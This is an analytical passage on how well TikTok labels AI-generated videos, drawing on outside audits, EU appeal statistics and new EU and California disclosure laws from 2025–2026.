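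TikTok USDS Joint Venture can now set different labeling rules, and TikTok's legal terms have already diverged. Duong and Naidu (2026), in *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*, found that a dedicated American version had replaced the global terms, which had included a few local paragraphs. The labeling rules, however, are in the Community Guidelines. The venture reported to California's attorney general on 1 April 2026 that those guidelines had not changed since the previous report, so American users were still under the same disclosure rule that spring. It also said that it used Content Credentials to identify and label AI content from other platforms.

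The venture does not appear to have said publicly whether it supports the PAI framework. In the California report, it describes its moderation practices without mentioning PAI. TikTok's American company had cited both the framework and the case study when it wrote to Warner two years earlier, though Warner, unlike California, had asked about cooperation between platforms.

The division of responsibilities could also affect who can read the watermark. The venture controls moderation, but TikTok's global business manages how the product works across borders. TikTok was still running the American app itself when it wrote in 2025 that "only we can read" the watermark, and it is unclear whether the new operator can read it too.

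## Outside tests of TikTok's labels and the arrival of legal duties, 2025 and 2026

TikTok's totals show how many videos have an "AI-generated" label, but not how many should have one. In 2025, journalists and researchers began to test the labeling in two ways. Some posted AI videos themselves and checked whether a label appeared. Others took videos that were already on the platform, judged which were synthetic and counted how many of those had labels.

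### Test uploads

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported its first audit of AI labeling in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest, the most effective at labeling images, labeled 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labeled only the videos that Indicator had made with TikTok's in-app tool.

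The testers almost certainly left the creator label off when they posted their videos. TikTok displays a label whenever an uploader turns that setting on, so the videos from outside tools would otherwise have had one too. The audit therefore tested whether TikTok automatically labels AI-generated videos when a careless or dishonest uploader does not.

TikTok, Meta and Pinterest declined to comment on the record. On background, they did not dispute the findings and said that labeling was a work in progress that would improve. PAI's Claire Leibowicz told Indicator that the investigation proved the need for "rigorous verification". She asked companies with genuine technical problems to describe them specifically so that others could help, and not to "use complexity as a shield for inaction". PAI does not audit its supporters, so under its current policy outsiders would have to do the verification.

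In the same month, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) described a smaller test. The reporters made one video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file had Content Credentials naming OpenAI. They posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, and it put the notice in a description that viewers have to open. TikTok showed no label and did not respond to the Post's request for comment. All eight platforms stripped the credentials from the published copy, so viewers could not inspect them.

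One video is a very small sample, but this one should have been easy to label. The file contained a record of the tool that generated it, and TikTok had announced 17 months earlier that it would read such records.

TikTok did better in Indicator's second audit, in March 2026. Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. TikTok labeled about a third of them. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube roughly half, and Instagram 15 of 105 images.

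Some of the failures began with how the generators marked their output. Meta AI did not appear to attach Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta AI instead put a simpler tag in the file's photo metadata. Instagram recognized some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Google and OpenAI both used Content Credentials but followed different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's.

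These differences do not account for all of TikTok's misses. LinkedIn labeled 67% of the material, recognizing everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, so a platform could reach that share by reading Content Credentials alone. TikTok labeled half as much as LinkedIn, so it probably missed at least half of the files that LinkedIn could read. Indicator also found that results varied with the upload device, so some versions of TikTok's app may mishandle files.

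### Videos already on the platform

AI Forensics, a research group that studies platforms' algorithms, collected the top 30 TikTok search results for hashtags such as #trump, #health and #history in Spain, Germany and Poland on two days in June 2025 (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*). Two people judged whether each video contained AI-generated imagery, without seeing its labels or hashtags. About a quarter of the results did.

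Of that AI content, 58% had no disclosure on the first day and 41% had none on the second. The researchers counted hashtags and written notes as disclosures, as TikTok's rules do. Creators added all but one of the labels. Labels appeared on 53% of videos made entirely with AI, but on only 17% of those that mixed AI with real footage. This gap is consistent with TikTok's vague rules about significant edits. Not every unlabeled video broke the rules, because up to a fifth of the AI content was not photorealistic.

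For a larger study, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Accounts*, followed 354 accounts that post almost nothing but AI-generated content. They reported the labels on about 25,000 posts from August and September 2025:

| Disclosure | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Creator label | 30% |
| Note or hashtag in the description | 12% |
| Label added by TikTok | 1.4% |
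| None, and apparently classified by TikTok as not AI | 1.2% |

Only 10% of the creators labeled their posts consistently, and about 30% never did.

The 1.4% figure somewhat understates TikTok's detection, since the company has little reason to label a post whose uploader has already disclosed the use of AI. TikTok labeled about 2.4% of the roughly 14,600 posts without such a disclosure, which is still very low for accounts that post AI videos day after day. The sample does not represent TikTok as a whole, because the researchers found the accounts through a feed they had trained to recommend such content. They also treated an account's posts as AI-generated without checking each one.

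TikTok's European figures give a different impression. In *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report*, Greer (2025), a TikTok policy director, reported 8.7 million creator-labeled videos and about 5.5 million automatically labeled ones in the first half of 2025, so TikTok applied nearly two-fifths of the labels itself. Both sets of figures can be right. Greer credited more consistent labeling partly to changes in TikTok's own AI features, and Indicator found that TikTok did label the output of its in-app tool. Accounts that mass-produce AI videos often use outside generators, and TikTok's automatic labeling has performed much worse on videos made with those tools.

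Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, published in March 2026, covered posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Fact-checkers reviewed 500 posts per platform in each country on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, and widely viewed posts were more likely to be selected. About a quarter of the TikTok posts contained false or misleading claims, and 24% of those used AI-generated images or video. More than half of the AI-generated misinformation on TikTok concerned health.

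Across all six platforms, only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation had a visible label from either the platform or the creator. Science Feedback also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube, and found no labels on the other platforms. These figures are probably each platform's contribution to the total, which would mean most of the labeled posts were on TikTok. They add up to about 16.5%, and they cannot be the rates within each platform because the overall rate is higher than all of them. The sample sizes and percentages imply about 120 AI-generated misleading posts on TikTok and about 200 across all the platforms. TikTok's contribution would then be about 28 labeled posts, or roughly a quarter of its 120.

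### Why the rates differ

| Test | Material | Share labeled on TikTok | Includes creator disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, June 2025 | Top search results | 42%, then 59% | Yes |
| AI Forensics, August–September 2025 | Accounts posting almost only AI content | About 43% | Yes |
| Indicator, October 2025 | Test uploads | Only videos from TikTok's own tool | Almost certainly not |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video | None | No |
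| Science Feedback, October 2025 | Widely viewed misinformation | Roughly a quarter (estimate) | Yes |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Test uploads | About a third | Almost certainly not |

The AI Forensics samples have higher labeling rates mainly because many ordinary uploaders disclose their use of AI. When testers leave the creator label off, TikTok has to recognize the video by itself. TikTok did this poorly in both kinds of study in 2025. Indicator found no labels on videos from outside tools, and AI Forensics found very few labels that TikTok had added.

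People who post misleading videos have less reason to disclose AI than people who post animated cats, which probably explains why Science Feedback's labeling rate is lower than AI Forensics' rates. The most harmful videos may therefore be among the least likely to have labels. Many of them would break TikTok's rules even with a label, because the company bans some kinds of misleading AI content.

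None of these studies used a random sample of TikTok's AI videos, so their rates are not estimates of the platform's overall label coverage. Still, a large share of AI content lacked a label in every sample of existing posts. The results also show some improvement in automatic labeling between October 2025 and March 2026, although Indicator's two audits may not have used the same mix of generators.

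### Does a missed label breach the framework?

Practice 12 covers only synthetic content that a distributor "confidently detect[s]", so a missed label on a video with no metadata or watermark is hard to call a breach. The case for a breach is slightly stronger with the Meta AI images because they contained a tag, but TikTok had promised to read Content Credentials, not every kind of metadata.

The Sora video is the clearest failure, because its file contained Content Credentials, which TikTok had told Senator Warner were enough to recognize such content with confidence. TikTok breached practice 12 if it read the credentials and showed no label, because it would then have detected the content without disclosing it. If it never read them, it detected nothing, and on a literal reading the practice did not apply.

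The first possibility is plausible. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. He did not name TikTok. Under the second possibility, TikTok would comply with the letter of practice 12, but only because it had failed to use a method it had publicly adopted. In either case, TikTok fell short of its own May 2024 announcement, which is more specific than the framework.

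Practices 18 and 19, which cover finding harmful synthetic media and acting on it, matter more for the misinformation in Science Feedback's sample. The data show that such videos reached large audiences, but not whether TikTok knew about them.

### Removals and appeals

TikTok also makes mistakes in the other direction, by removing videos that follow its rules. Its reports under the European Union's disinformation code include appeals against removals under its policy on AI-generated and edited media. In the first half of 2025, TikTok received 2,344 such appeals in the EU and reversed its decision in 1,839 cases, or 78.5%. TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026) shows that both the number of appeals and the success rate then rose:

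| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | Fewer than 25,000* | 170,680 |
| Appeals | 2,344 | 37,409 |
| Successful appeals | 1,839 | 32,783 |
| Success rate | 78.5% | 87.6% |
| Removed before anyone viewed them | 29% | 92% |

*Includes Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The other figures are for the EU only.

The 87.6% figure covers only removals that users appealed. Most users never appealed, and people are more likely to do so when they think they have a good case, so the figure can't be taken as TikTok's error rate for all removals. Videos restored on appeal equalled about 19% of all removals in the same half-year. This share is approximate because users have 180 days to appeal, so some cases will have carried over from one period to the next. The true error rate could be higher than 19%, since some people accept a wrongful removal, or lower if TikTok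 was generous in its reviews.

Still, 19% is high. TikTok (2026) said it restored fewer than 5% of removed videos overall in the last three months of 2025. The comparison is rough because the periods and regions differ, but it suggests that TikTok finds AI content unusually hard to judge. In the first half of 2025, TikTok restored only about 7% of the AI content it had removed.

Removals rose roughly sevenfold between the two periods, reversing a 53% fall that Greer had presented in September 2025 under the heading "clearer labels, fewer takedowns". TikTok also began to remove most of these videos before anyone had seen them, which suggests greater use of automated screening. Faster screening may have led to more mistakes. TikTok also renamed the policy between the two reports and may have changed what it counted. The videos it removed in the second half of the year had still received 513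 million views in the EU.

These figures show little about how TikTok enforces its labeling rule. The report's list of what the policy prohibits includes misleading AI videos of crisis events and the likenesses of private adults used without permission, but not realistic videos that merely lack a label. TikTok does not report separately how many videos it removed for lacking a label.

### Whether labels change what viewers do

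Even a correct label may have little effect on what people watch and share. Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* quotes two studies from 2025. One found that labels "did not significantly change" how users engaged with posts. The other found that labels saying only that AI had generated the content tended to have little effect on how likely people said they were to engage with it. AI Forensics likewise found no relevant link between a TikTok video's label and its reach in either of its studies.

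If a label is meant to help people understand what they are watching, it can succeed even when they watch and share the video anyway. Arosha Bandara of the Open University told the Post that his research with Dilrukshi Gamage had found labels effective at telling viewers that content was fake. On TikTok, Stanusch and colleagues found that commenters were more likely to discuss AI when the creator had disclosed it, and that the link was weaker for TikTok's generic label. This is a correlation, and creators who disclose AI may simply attract different audiences.

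### From voluntary practices to law

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator in March 2026 that its results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". By then, California and the EU had passed laws that make parts of the framework legal requirements.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic output so that software can detect it. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this, unless the use is purely personal. As Stanusch and colleagues note, these duties do not apply to platforms that only distribute the content. The act, as adopted in 2024, sets 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers more time to mark the output of systems already on the market.

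TikTok is a provider of its own generative tools, though, and for those tools the AI Act replaces the "best efforts" of practice 6 with a legal duty. The act also requires marks to work across different systems as far as technically feasible. Content Credentials fit that requirement better than a watermark that only TikTok can read.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms, including TikTok, to reduce the systemic risks that their services create. Article 35(1)(k) mentions prominent markings on synthetic media that people could mistake for real. Stanusch and colleagues treat this as a clear statement that platforms should mark such media, but Science Feedback wrote in March 2026 that no provision explicitly required platforms to label AI content systematically. Its reading is closer to the text, which lists markings among the measures that a platform's response "may include".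 A platform that labels few synthetic videos would still have to show that it was reducing the risk in other ways.

The DSA has also given more weight to the disinformation code. Companies still choose whether to sign it, but since July 2025 signatories have faced audits, and regulators can use the code as a benchmark for compliance with the DSA. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), the signatories' reports published in March 2026, including TikTok's, were the first since the change.

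California's law applies to platforms more directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 853, an amendment to the AI Transparency Act, in October 2025. The Washington Post reported that large platforms will have to make data that reveals the use of AI in a post "conspicuously available". The signed bill applies this requirement from 1 January 2027, although the Post gave the starting year as 2026. From 2 August 2026, large AI providers have to mark their output and offer a free tool that shows whether content came from their systems. TikTok's public checker fits that description.

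The California rule is stricter than practice 12 for files that contain a usable record, because TikTok's duty will depend on what is in the file, not on how confident the company is. The rule covers cases like the Post's Sora video, and TikTok could hardly make the record available to viewers while deleting it from the published copy. The duty will presumably fall on the joint venture that now operates the app in the United States.

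Neither the AI Act nor the California act requires a platform to find synthetic videos that contain no signal. For those videos, practices 12 and 18 remain voluntary, and the DSA's general duty to reduce risk is the main legal pressure on TikTok to improve detection.
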